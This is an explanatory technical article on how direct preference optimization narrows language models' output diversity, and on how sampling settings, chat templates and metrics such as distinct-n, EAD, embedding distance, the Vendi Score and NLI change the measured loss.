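# Measuring loss of output diversity after direct preference optimization

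## What DPO trains and what it means for outputs to narrow

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where an annotator (a person or another model) has marked one answer as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique used to train ChatGPT. Judges usually like a model's answers better after this training, but the answers also tend to resemble one another more, so a user who asks for ten short stories may get ten versions of one story. Researchers call this a loss of output diversity. They measure it in several ways, and their conclusions can depend on the measure they choose.

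### Where DPO sits in training

The first stage of training a language model produces a base model, which has learned to continue text and little else. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B generates "George W. Bush" and then continues with text about Florida politics, an online gambling act and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later stages, generates Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

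The later stages of training are called post-training. In Lambert's account, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first trains the model on example answers, and preference tuning follows, using RLHF or a related method such as DPO. The newest addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, such as the result of a math problem. Olmo 3, a family of models with open weights and open training data, went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the reasoning version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.3 million SFT examples, about 200,000 preference pairs for DPO and about 105,000 prompts for RLVR. DPO therefore starts from a model that SFT has already changed, so the right baseline for measuring its effect is the SFT model rather than the base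 model.

### From a reward to a loss on pairs

RLHF and DPO rest on the same theory of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

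Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. RLHF fits a separate network, the reward model, to the annotators' choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), then trains the language model to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

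averaged over prompts. In this formula $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point and normally the SFT model. The first term favours answers with high reward. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the reference, and beta ($\beta$) sets its weight, so a lower beta allows more drift.

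This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The ideal model's probability for each answer is the reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/beta) and divided by $Z(x)$, the sum of those products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model tells one of two jokes, each half the time, and the reward of one is higher by 1. With beta at 1, the higher-reward joke's share rises to 73%. With beta at 0.1, it comes out about 22,000 times as often as the other. The other joke keeps some probability in both cases, but at the lower beta it would almost never appear.

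Computing $Z(x)$ is impractical for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible answer. DPO gets around the problem with a short piece of algebra, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out as follows:

1. Take the logarithm of the solution and solve it for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$.
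2. Put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears twice and cancels in the subtraction.
3. Replace the unknown ideal model $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and adjust its parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

The result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

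Minimizing the DPO loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with their relative probability under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient gives more weight to pairs the current model ranks more wrongly. Training uses only stored pairs, without a reward model or newly generated text.

The quantity $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ is called the implicit reward because it plays the same role in DPO as the reward model's score in RLHF. It is positive for an answer that training has made more likely and negative for one that training has made less likely. Beta sets how much the implicit reward changes for a given change in probability. When beta is 1, the loss assigns a preference 90% probability once the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one have risen ninefold.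 When beta is 0.1, the odds must rise by a factor of about 3.5 billion to reach the same 90%. Small changes per token can produce a factor that large, because the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens (the word fragments that a model generates one at a time). For a preferred answer of 200 tokens, a rise of about 12% in the probability of each would be enough.

### KL divergence and overoptimization

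The penalty in the objective is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's distribution has moved from the reference model's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model is zero when their distributions are the same, and it grows as the trained model gives more answers that the reference model rarely gives. DPO has no explicit KL term, but its loss ties the trained model to the reference model by comparing the probabilities that the two assign to each answer.

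KL divergence measures how far a trained model's output distribution is from the reference model's, and models at similar distances can differ greatly in diversity. Take a reference model with ten common answers at 9% each and ten rare ones at 1% each. A trained model that always gives the same common answer has a KL divergence of about 2.4 and no variety. One that spreads itself evenly over the ten rare answers has a KL divergence of about 2.3 but still has ten equally likely answers. Rafailov and colleagues nonetheless present the KL penalty as a way of maintaining diversity and preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of that idea in RLHF, in which repeated answers to the same prompt became less varied when the penalty was given more weight.

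The penalty is also meant to limit overoptimization, in which further training improves the training objective while the true quality of the answers falls. This can happen because a learned reward is only a proxy for what people want. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define overoptimization as the regime in which a higher proxy reward strictly means a lower true reward. To measure this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human annotators and tracked its score as a function of KL divergence from the initial model. KL divergence has since become the usual measure of optimization pressure, and Aouad and colleagues describe a consensus that developers should keep any post-trained model within a fixed KL budget.

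DPO shows the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) reports that as KL divergence increases, the win rate first rises and then falls, both for DPO and for two close relatives, IPO and SLiC. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4, as judge, prefers the model's answer. DPO can overoptimize without a separate reward model because the preference pairs cover a tiny part of all possible answers. Very different models therefore reach the same lowest loss, including some that put much of their probability on answers nobody compared.

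### What it means for outputs to narrow

Narrowing is a property of a model's distribution over possible answers to a prompt, so no single answer can show it. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* mentions the familiar complaint that ChatGPT seems unable to produce more than a handful of jokes. Each joke may be good, and a user would notice the problem only after asking repeatedly. Measuring diversity therefore requires either many sampled answers or the model's token probabilities. Showing that DPO narrowed the outputs requires measuring diversity on the same prompts before and after DPO.

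Researchers can assemble the sampled answers in two ways. Per-prompt diversity is how much repeated answers to the same prompt differ. Across-prompt diversity is how much answers to different prompts differ. Kirk and colleagues define both for any score $D$ that rates the variety of a set of texts. They draw $K$ answers to each of $N$ prompts (16 answers and 500 prompts in their experiments) and write $O_i$ for the set of answers to prompt $i$:

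$$\text{per-prompt} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i) \qquad\qquad \text{across-prompt} = D\big(\{\text{first answer in } O_i : i = 1,\dots,N\}\big)$$

A model that gives each prompt one fixed answer has no per-prompt diversity, but its answers can still vary greatly across prompts. For example, it might answer every request for a soup recipe with the same leek soup and every request for a poem about the sea with the same sonnet, and the two answers would have little in common. A model can also have the reverse fault, rewording its answer on every attempt but writing in the same style for every prompt.

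Kirk and colleagues compared an RLHF model with its SFT starting point on summaries of Reddit posts. The RLHF model's per-prompt diversity was much lower in both wording and meaning, while its across-prompt diversity was only slightly lower. They interpreted the small across-prompt drop as evidence that RLHF biases a model towards one style regardless of input. Their experiment provides definitions for later work on DPO, but it used a 7-billion-parameter model from the first LLaMA generation and did not test DPO itself.

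Losing variety makes a model less useful in some ways, and Karouzos and colleagues measured several of them in Olmo 3. Taking a majority vote over many sampled answers can improve a model's results, but only if the samples differ. Two Olmo 3 variants each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, but one's correct answers were twice as varied as the other's. Voting over 16 samples gained the more varied one 15% and the other 7%. In creative writing, the fully post-trained models beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, but the variety in 16 stories written to one prompt fell from the equivalent of 6.9 different stories to about 2.6. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about contested topics, the reasoning version lost 78% of the base model's variety in meaning, which risks letting one perspective crowd out others that people legitimately hold. The Kempner Institute's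 *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* raises a related concern about social scientists using models in place of human respondents, because a synthetic population is of little use if it lacks the diversity of a real one. The Olmo 3 figures for stories and contested topics cover all of post-training, and DPO accounts for only part of the loss. Some of the loss is also welcome, because variety falls when a model makes fewer mistakes.

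### Two disputed questions

Researchers disagree about whether DPO narrows outputs more or less than RLHF. The two methods have the same objective and, in theory, the same optimum. But RLHF learns from answers the model generates during training, while DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, so in practice they may produce different models.

They also disagree about whether a change in diversity is a better signal of overoptimization than KL divergence. KL divergence measures all drift, including drift that improves the answers, while a diversity measure tracks only changes in variety, which may or may not accompany a fall in quality.

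## Sampling answers and counting distinct phrases

Researchers compute every per-prompt measure from a set of answers they sample from the model, and how they sample affects the score. If two groups apply the same formula to the same pair of models but use different temperatures or prompt formats, one can find a large loss of diversity and the other a small one.

### How a sampler draws an answer

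To choose each token of an answer, a language model computes a score $z_i$ (a logit) for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the sampler turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ the sampler uses the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature shifts probability towards tokens that were already likely, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. In the limit as $T$ approaches zero, the sampler always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), so repeated answers to the same prompt are identical.

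Most samplers also cut off unlikely tokens. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) describes the common rules. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p keeps tokens in order of decreasing probability until their combined probability reaches a threshold $p$. The sampler then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

Suppose the next word of a story decides where it takes place, and the model gives the sea a probability of 60%, a forest 30% and a city 10%. At temperature 1.0 with top-p at 0.7, the sea alone falls short of the threshold, so the sampler keeps the sea and the forest, at 67% and 33%. A temperature of 0.6 changes the three probabilities to 73%, 23% and 4%, and top-p at 0.95 then keeps the sea and the forest again, at 76% and 24%. Neither sampler can produce a story set in a city, although sampling from the model's original probabilities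 would set about one story in ten there.

### Four protocols compared

Many studies follow the design Kirk and colleagues used for RLHF, sampling 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (January 2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras used this design at temperature 1.0 to measure the variety of summaries from models tuned with DPO and several other methods. In their April study of Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues kept the 16 answers per prompt but lowered the temperature to 0.6.

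*Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) studied stories, using fewer prompts and more answers per prompt. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) drew ten answers per prompt to study how the prompt's format affects variety.

| Study | Prompts | Answers per prompt | Sampling settings | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues, January 2026 | 500 | 16 | temperature 1.0 | summaries |
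| Karouzos and colleagues, April 2026 | 500 for most tasks | 16 | temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | 15 tasks, from algebra to stories |
| Peeperkorn and colleagues | 53 | 50 | temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 | stories of up to 500 tokens |
| Yun and colleagues | 512 per dataset | 10 | temperature 1.0, top-p 0.9 | commonsense answers and stories |

Sampling more answers per prompt makes a study more likely to catch rare outputs. If a model writes a certain kind of story 5% of the time, that kind has a 56% chance of appearing at least once in 16 answers and a 92% chance in 50. The number of answers also affects some diversity scores. The ratio of distinct phrases to total phrases falls as answers are added, because later answers repeat phrases from earlier ones, so these ratios are comparable only between sets of the same size. The average distance between pairs of answers has the same expected value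 for 10 answers as for 50.

The choice of prompts affects measured diversity because some tasks leave more room for variety than others. For the base version of Olmo 3, the embedding distance between answers (a measure of difference in meaning) was 0.15 on algebra problems and 0.54 on story prompts. Peeperkorn and colleagues had only 53 prompts because they needed at least 50 human stories for each as a benchmark for the models. They compared models prompt by prompt with a paired statistical test, which keeps differences between prompts from obscuring differences between models.

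In another unusual step, Peeperkorn and colleagues began each of the 50 answers with the first 20 tokens of a different human story, for both base and instruction-tuned models. They did this because base models often respond to a writing prompt with repetitive text or something that is not a story. A diversity measure would count some of these failures as variety, which would exaggerate the loss from later training.

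The fix introduces an error in the other direction because the model now receives 50 slightly different prompts. Even a model with only one continuation for each opening could produce 50 different stories. This variety probably makes the measured loss smaller than the loss a user would notice when repeating one request. Peeperkorn and colleagues list the openings as a limitation, but argue that they would otherwise be comparing different kinds of text.

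Length limits can also distort a comparison. A study that cuts off long stories at 500 tokens compares mostly their beginnings and discards more text from models that write longer ones. In their Olmo 3 study, Karouzos and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens, which leaves room for the long reasoning that some of the models write before answering. They removed this reasoning before computing any score, so their results describe the variety of final answers but don't show whether the reasoning also varied.

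### Temperature

Lowering the temperature makes any model less varied, but it does not affect all models equally. Suppose that DPO changes the story model from the earlier example, so that it now gives the sea 90%, a forest 8% and a city 2%. A simple measure of variety is the chance that two stories have different settings. With no top-p cutoff, the same two models give these results:

| Temperature | Chance of different settings before DPO | After DPO | Loss |
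|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 41% | 4% | 91% |
| 1.0 | 54% | 18% | 66% |
| 2.0 | 63% | 47% | 25% |

A researcher could therefore report a loss of 91% or 25% without changing either model. At a temperature close to zero, the difference would disappear because both models would always choose the sea.

In the Olmo 3 study, Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, although the recommended settings for the base model are temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.7. Using the same settings throughout is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of training. Using each model's recommended settings would come closer to what its users experience, and can give different results.

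Karouzos and colleagues sampled the base model with both the recommended settings and the shared ones to check how much their choice of settings mattered. The shared settings reduced its embedding distance by 11% on average and its variety of wording by 18%, but increased embedding distance by 10% on news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail. They compared the 11% with the 62% of the base model's embedding distance that the reasoning version lost during SFT, and concluded that temperature could not explain the losses they had found.

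The check supports that conclusion for the largest losses, but it covered only the base model, and the example above shows that the result also depends on how much variety the trained models would regain at temperature 1.0. The recommended settings also combine a higher temperature, which adds variety, with a stricter top-p, which removes it, so the 11% is the net effect of both changes. An effect of that size matters more for DPO than for SFT. In the reasoning version, DPO removed only 4% of the base model's embedding distance, and even a modest difference in settings between the SFT and DPO checkpoints could have a much larger effect than that.

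Raising the temperature causes a different problem, because some of the added variety consists of mistakes. Troshin and colleagues give the example of a word problem about a girl buying sports gear. When the model has to write the price of her cleats, the most probable token is 20, which leads to the correct total of 115. If the sampler picks 30 instead, the solution is different but wrong, with a total of 105. Troshin and colleagues therefore drew 25 answers per problem and measured diversity only among the correct ones.

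### Chat templates

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, called the chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. When a user later sends a request, the software puts it into the same template. A base model has had no such training, so researchers usually give it plain text. If they compare it with a DPO model that receives the template, they change both the model and the prompt format.

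Yun and colleagues measured the effect of the format alone by giving five instruction-tuned models the same requests on nine tasks, both with the full template and as bare instructions. The bare instructions produced more variety in 41 of the 45 comparisons. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed short stories from the ROCStory collection, embedding distance doubled from 0.19 with the template to 0.38 without it. On a more open set of writing prompts, it rose from 0.33 to 0.42.

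In another test, the researchers asked a model 1,024 times for a random news item. The bare instruction produced headlines about sports, health, politics and other subjects, while nearly all the headlines from the templated prompt were about science.

One of the five models, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, was trained with SFT but not DPO, and its answers were less varied with the template on eight of the nine tasks. The template effect therefore does not depend on DPO. Researchers who compare a base model on plain text with a DPO model on templated text will mistakenly attribute some of this effect to DPO. They can avoid this by comparing the SFT and DPO checkpoints, since both can use the same template.

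The special markers are only part of the cause. Yun and colleagues replaced them with meaningless markers in the same layout, and in another version with only plain-text labels for the user and the assistant. The plain labels recovered some variety, but the answers were still clearly less varied than those to the bare instruction. Asking for creativity inside the template had mixed results. With a small Llama model, embedding distance on the writing prompts rose only from 0.33 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 for the bare instruction. Travel recommendations became more varied than those from the bare instruction, but the variety of book recommendations fell by more than half.

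Dropping the template also lowers answer quality. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the template and then tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. It solved 39% of them with the template and 24% without. On general questions, a reward model also scored the templated answers higher. Some of the variety that returns without the template therefore likely comes from poorer answers, as it does at high temperatures.

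A version of the same model trained and tested without any template suggests that the trade-off is avoidable on some tasks. It solved 44% of the math problems, and its embedding distance on the writing prompts was 0.53, compared with 0.42 for the templated model with its template and 0.55 for the templated model on bare instructions. The benefit was much smaller on ROCStory, where the untemplated model scored 0.40 and the templated model scored 0.36 with its template and 0.47 on bare instructions.

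The chat template explains only part of the gap in variety between base and instruction-tuned models. Peeperkorn and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned models with both a chat prompt and the plain completion prompt they used for the base models. The chat prompt reduced variety in almost every comparison, but the instruction-tuned models were less varied than their base models even with the plain prompt, so much of the loss must come from the trained weights.

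Changing other parts of the format can also raise the diversity score while lowering quality. Karouzos and colleagues made the reasoning version of Olmo 3 answer directly by inserting an empty reasoning block at the start of each answer. They concluded that this did not restore diversity. Their scores support this for most tasks, but on all three summarization tasks the final model's embedding distance roughly doubled. Its summaries also became much worse. For summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news, the share that a judge preferred to the human reference fell from 98% to 50%.

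### Distinct-n

Once researchers have a set of answers, the simplest way to score its variety is to count phrases. An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. Distinct-n, which Jiwei Li and colleagues introduced for conversation models in 2016, pools the n-grams from all the answers and divides the number of different ones, $N$, by the total, $C$:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{N}{C}$$

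A value near 1 means that almost no phrase occurs twice, and a value near 0 means heavy repetition. Consider two sets of travel advice, each with four answers:

- Visit Rome, Visit Oslo, Visit Lima, Visit Cairo
- Visit Rome, See Rome, Try Rome, Choose Rome

Each set has eight words, of which five are different, so distinct-1 is 0.625 for both. But the first set includes four cities and the second only one, so a traveller would find the first far more varied. Distinct-1 misses this difference because it counts a new verb the same as a new destination. Counting pairs of words does not help, because all four pairs in each set are different and distinct-2 is 1 for both.

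Distinct-n also depends on text length. If a writer picks every word at random from a list of 1,000, a 100-word text will contain about 95 different words, for a distinct-1 of 0.95. Distinct-1 falls to about 0.63 for a 1,000-word text and 0.20 for a 5,000-word text. The writer's method is the same each time, but longer texts have more chances to repeat a word. If DPO makes a model's answers longer, distinct-n can therefore fall even when the model has lost no variety.

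Pooling answers can distort the score in two more ways. Peeperkorn and colleagues point out that when answers differ in length, a few long ones with many unusual words can inflate the score of the whole set. Filtering for quality, as Troshin and colleagues do, can also change how much text is counted. If one model solves a problem in 24 of 25 attempts and another in 5, pooling the correct answers gives the stronger model almost five times as much text and therefore more repetition.

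### Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams

Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) are an attempt to remove the length bias. Instead of dividing by the total number of n-grams, the measure divides by the number of different ones that random drawing would produce in a text of the same length. With a vocabulary of $V$ equally likely items, the denominator follows in three steps:

1. The chance that one draw misses a particular item is $\frac{V-1}{V}$.
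2. The chance that all $C$ draws miss it is $\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^C$, so the chance that it appears at least once is one minus this.
3. Adding up this chance over all $V$ items gives the expected number of different items.

The score is then

$$\mathrm{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

The writer with the 1,000-word list now scores about 1 at every length. Both studies by Karouzos and colleagues calculate EAD for sequences of one to five tokens and average the results.

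The correction assumes that all items are equally likely, but in real text words such as "the" and "of" recur constantly, so the number of different words levels off much sooner than it would under uniform random drawing. The correction also depends on $V$, which Karouzos and colleagues set to the size of the model's token vocabulary in the Olmo 3 study. With a vocabulary of 100,000, sixteen answers of 100 tokens each contain 1,600 tokens, and the formula gives an expected count of 1,587 different tokens. For sixteen answers of 1,000 tokens, the expected count is 14,786 out of 16,000. The denominator is less than 1% below the total in the first case and about 8% below it in the second, so the correction removes little of the length bias in counts of single tokens.

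The bias can reverse for longer sequences. Five-token sequences seldom recur in ordinary text, and if all 16,000 in a set were different, dividing by 14,786 would give a score of 1.08. Karouzos and colleagues cap the score at 1. Researchers who use EAD to compare models with very different answer lengths should therefore report the lengths too. Karouzos and colleagues found no consistent relationship between length and diversity across their 15 tasks, but they measured diversity by embedding distance and averaged over all the models, so their result provides little evidence about length bias in EAD.

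EAD also does not distinguish the two sets of travel advice, because it depends only on $N$, $C$ and $V$, which are the same for both. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, each set scores 0.627.

### Self-BLEU

Self-BLEU measures overlap between answers instead of counting phrases across the whole set. BLEU, a machine translation metric, scores a translation by how many of its n-grams also appear in reference translations. To calculate self-BLEU, a researcher scores each answer with all the other answers as references and averages the scores. A higher self-BLEU means that the answers share more of their wording and are therefore less diverse.

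Self-BLEU compares each answer with the others, so it is less sensitive than distinct-n to repetition within one answer. It is still sensitive to the number of answers, because each additional answer is another reference that could contain a match. It also does not distinguish the two sets of travel advice, because in both sets every answer shares exactly one of its two words with the others and no pair of words recurs. Yun and colleagues reported self-BLEU and distinct-n only in an appendix. They relied on embedding distance for their main results, citing earlier evidence that embeddings measure diversity better than n-grams.

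### When wording and meaning diverge

Olmo 3 shows the same pattern as the artificial travel advice example. On story prompts, EAD rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final reasoning version, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained models express the same content in varied vocabulary.

Repetition within answers could partly explain the rise in EAD. A base model that keeps repeating one sentence will have a low EAD even if its 16 stories have nothing in common, because pooled counts do not separate repetition within an answer from similarity between answers. The sampling settings also contributed, since the base model's EAD on these prompts was 0.36 at its recommended settings, though that is still less than half the trained model's score.

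Comparing the SFT and DPO checkpoints is more informative because it leaves out the base model. In the Instruct version of Olmo 3, which answers without a separate reasoning passage, EAD rose at the DPO stage on 12 of the 15 tasks, while embedding distance fell on 14. A researcher who measured only EAD would have concluded that DPO usually made this model's answers more varied.

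## Measuring differences in meaning and counting distinct answers

Phrase counts can give four differently worded recommendations of Rome the same score as recommendations of four different cities. To measure variety in meaning, researchers usually use another model to judge how similar two answers are. They then average the similarity scores over all pairs of answers, or use them to count the different answers in the set.

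To see how the calculations differ, suppose a user asks each of two models four times what to cook for dinner. One model suggests soup twice and curry twice, and the other suggests soup three times and curry once. Identical suggestions have a similarity of 1, and different ones have a similarity of 0.

### Embedding distance

An embedding model converts a text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors then serves as a similarity score. To score a set of $N$ answers, researchers:

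1. Convert each answer into a vector $e_i$.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors.
3. Subtract the average similarity from 1.

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Four dinner suggestions make six pairs. With two soups and two curries, two pairs are identical and four are different, so the distance is 4/6, or 0.67. With three soups and one curry, three pairs are identical and three are different, so the distance is 3/6, or 0.50.

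Scores for real answers depend on the embedding model. Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety of correct solutions to HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with both a general-purpose embedding model and UniXcoder, which specializes in code. Between the SFT and DPO checkpoints of Olmo 3 Instruct, the embedding distance between solutions fell by 13% with the general model and 32% with UniXcoder. After the final RLVR stage, the distance fell slightly with the general model, from 0.095 to 0.091, but rose with UniXcoder, from 0.113 to 0.142. A third measure, which compares the programs' syntax trees, had risen from 0.59 to 0.67 at the DPO stage, so DPO made the correct programs more varied in structure even though both embedding models showed them becoming more alike.

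Embedding distance also mixes content with topic and style. One answer arguing for a new tram line and another arguing against it share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so their vectors may be close. The vectors for the same argument written as a poem and as a memo may be further apart. Researchers can measure parts of style separately. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) lists measures of sentence structure based on sequences of parts of speech or on the similarity of syntax trees.

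A fall in distance also doesn't show what disappeared. Karouzos and colleagues point out that a model could keep a high score while losing whole viewpoints, or get a low score while keeping the viewpoints that matter most.

### The Vendi Score

The Vendi Score converts the same kind of similarities into an effective number of dissimilar answers. The calculation has three steps:

1. Put the similarities of all pairs into an $N \times N$ matrix $\mathbf{K}$, with 1 on the diagonal because every answer is identical to itself.
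2. Divide the matrix by $N$ and find its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$, which add up to 1.
3. Take the exponential of their entropy.

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

Eigenvalues equal to zero add nothing to the sum. For two soups and two curries, the matrix is

$$\mathbf{K} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

When similarities are only 0 or 1, each nonzero eigenvalue of $\mathbf{K}/4$ is the share of one dish among the suggestions. Here the shares are 1/2 and 1/2, the entropy is $\log 2$, and the Vendi Score is 2. For the second model's three soups and one curry, the shares are 3/4 and 1/4, and the score is about 1.75. The score is lower because the model suggests the two dishes unevenly.

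The Vendi Score always lies between 1 and $N$, which Peeperkorn and colleagues consider easier to interpret than an unbounded measure. They also value being able to choose the similarity function. In their study of stories, they calculated one Vendi Score from n-gram counts to measure diversity of wording and another from embeddings to measure diversity of meaning. Karouzos and colleagues calculated the Vendi Score and embedding distance from the same cosine similarities, so they warn that agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

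The phrase "effective number" can mislead when similarities lie between 0 and 1, as they do for real text. Sixteen distinct stories with a cosine similarity of 0.80 between every pair would have a Vendi Score of only 2.7. The final reasoning version of Olmo 3 scored 2.6 on story prompts, with an average similarity of 0.80. That score could equally come from a model that keeps returning to two or three plots or from one that writes sixteen moderately similar stories. Someone would have to read or group the stories to tell which.

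The Vendi Score also depends on the number of answers. If every pair of stories has a similarity of 0.46, the average for the Olmo 3 base model, then 16 stories score about 8 and 50 stories score about 16, although the embedding distance is 0.54 in both cases. Researchers can therefore compare Vendi Scores only for sets of the same size.

### Entailment and contradiction

Embedding distance is poorly suited to questions where people take opposing positions on one subject. A natural language inference (NLI) model addresses this more directly. Given two sentences, it estimates the probability that one entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues calculate NLI diversity with a method based on work by Stasaski and Hearst from 2022:

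1. For each pair of answers, subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment.
2. Repeat the calculation with the answers in the opposite order and average the two results, which gives a similarity $s_{ij}$ between −1 and 1.
3. Average the similarities over all pairs and subtract the result from 1.

A set of identical answers scores about 0, unrelated answers score about 1, and answers that all contradict one another would score 2. If the model treats soup and curry as unrelated, the two dinner sets score 0.67 and 0.50, the same as their embedding distances. If the question were whether to build the tram line, two yeses and two noes would score 1.33, and three yeses and one no would score 1.00.

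NLI models learn from single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues compare longer answers sentence by sentence, matching the sentences by position. Two answers that make the same points in a different order can therefore look unrelated.

A high diversity score may also come from mistakes. On the GSM8K math problems, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 had an NLI diversity of 0.70 when it reasoned first, and 0.87 when Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the reasoning. Its embedding distance hardly changed, but its accuracy fell from 93% to 75%. They conclude that the model was producing varied wrong answers rather than varied correct strategies.

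Contested topics have no answer key. On the PRISM conversations, the same model lost most of the base model's embedding distance, but its NLI diversity was still 1.04, compared with 1.09 for the base model. A score above 1 means that contradiction outweighs entailment. The model may have expressed several positions in similar language, or it may have been incoherent, and Karouzos and colleagues say they cannot determine which.

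### Counting distinct answers

The most intuitive measure is the number of different answers in the set. Counting is easy when each answer is a city name, but for stories or advice, researchers need a rule for when two answers count as the same. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,100 prompts with many acceptable answers, treats two answers as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one answer.

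Their method has four steps:

1. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of model answers as equivalent or different. They trained a classifier on 1,000 pairs and kept 100 for testing.
2. They sampled ten answers to each prompt at temperature 1.
3. They went through the answers in order, using the classifier to compare each one with a randomly chosen member of every existing group. An answer joined the first group with a match, or started a new group if there was none.
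4. They counted the groups.

The researchers tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 different answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. In five sample answers about the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid every time, while eight human respondents named eight different cars. These scores are for finished models, so they do not isolate the effect of DPO. They also apply only to independent samples. When the researchers left earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, the three large models they tried roughly matched the variety of the eight people's answers.

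A count ignores how often each answer appears, so it is 2 for both dinner sets. Larger sets show how much the choice of measure can matter:

| Set of suggestions | Embedding distance | Vendi Score | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 soups, 2 curries | 0.67 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 3 soups, 1 curry | 0.50 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 8 soups, 8 curries | 0.53 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 11 soups, 5 other dishes once each | 0.54 | 3.1 | 6 |

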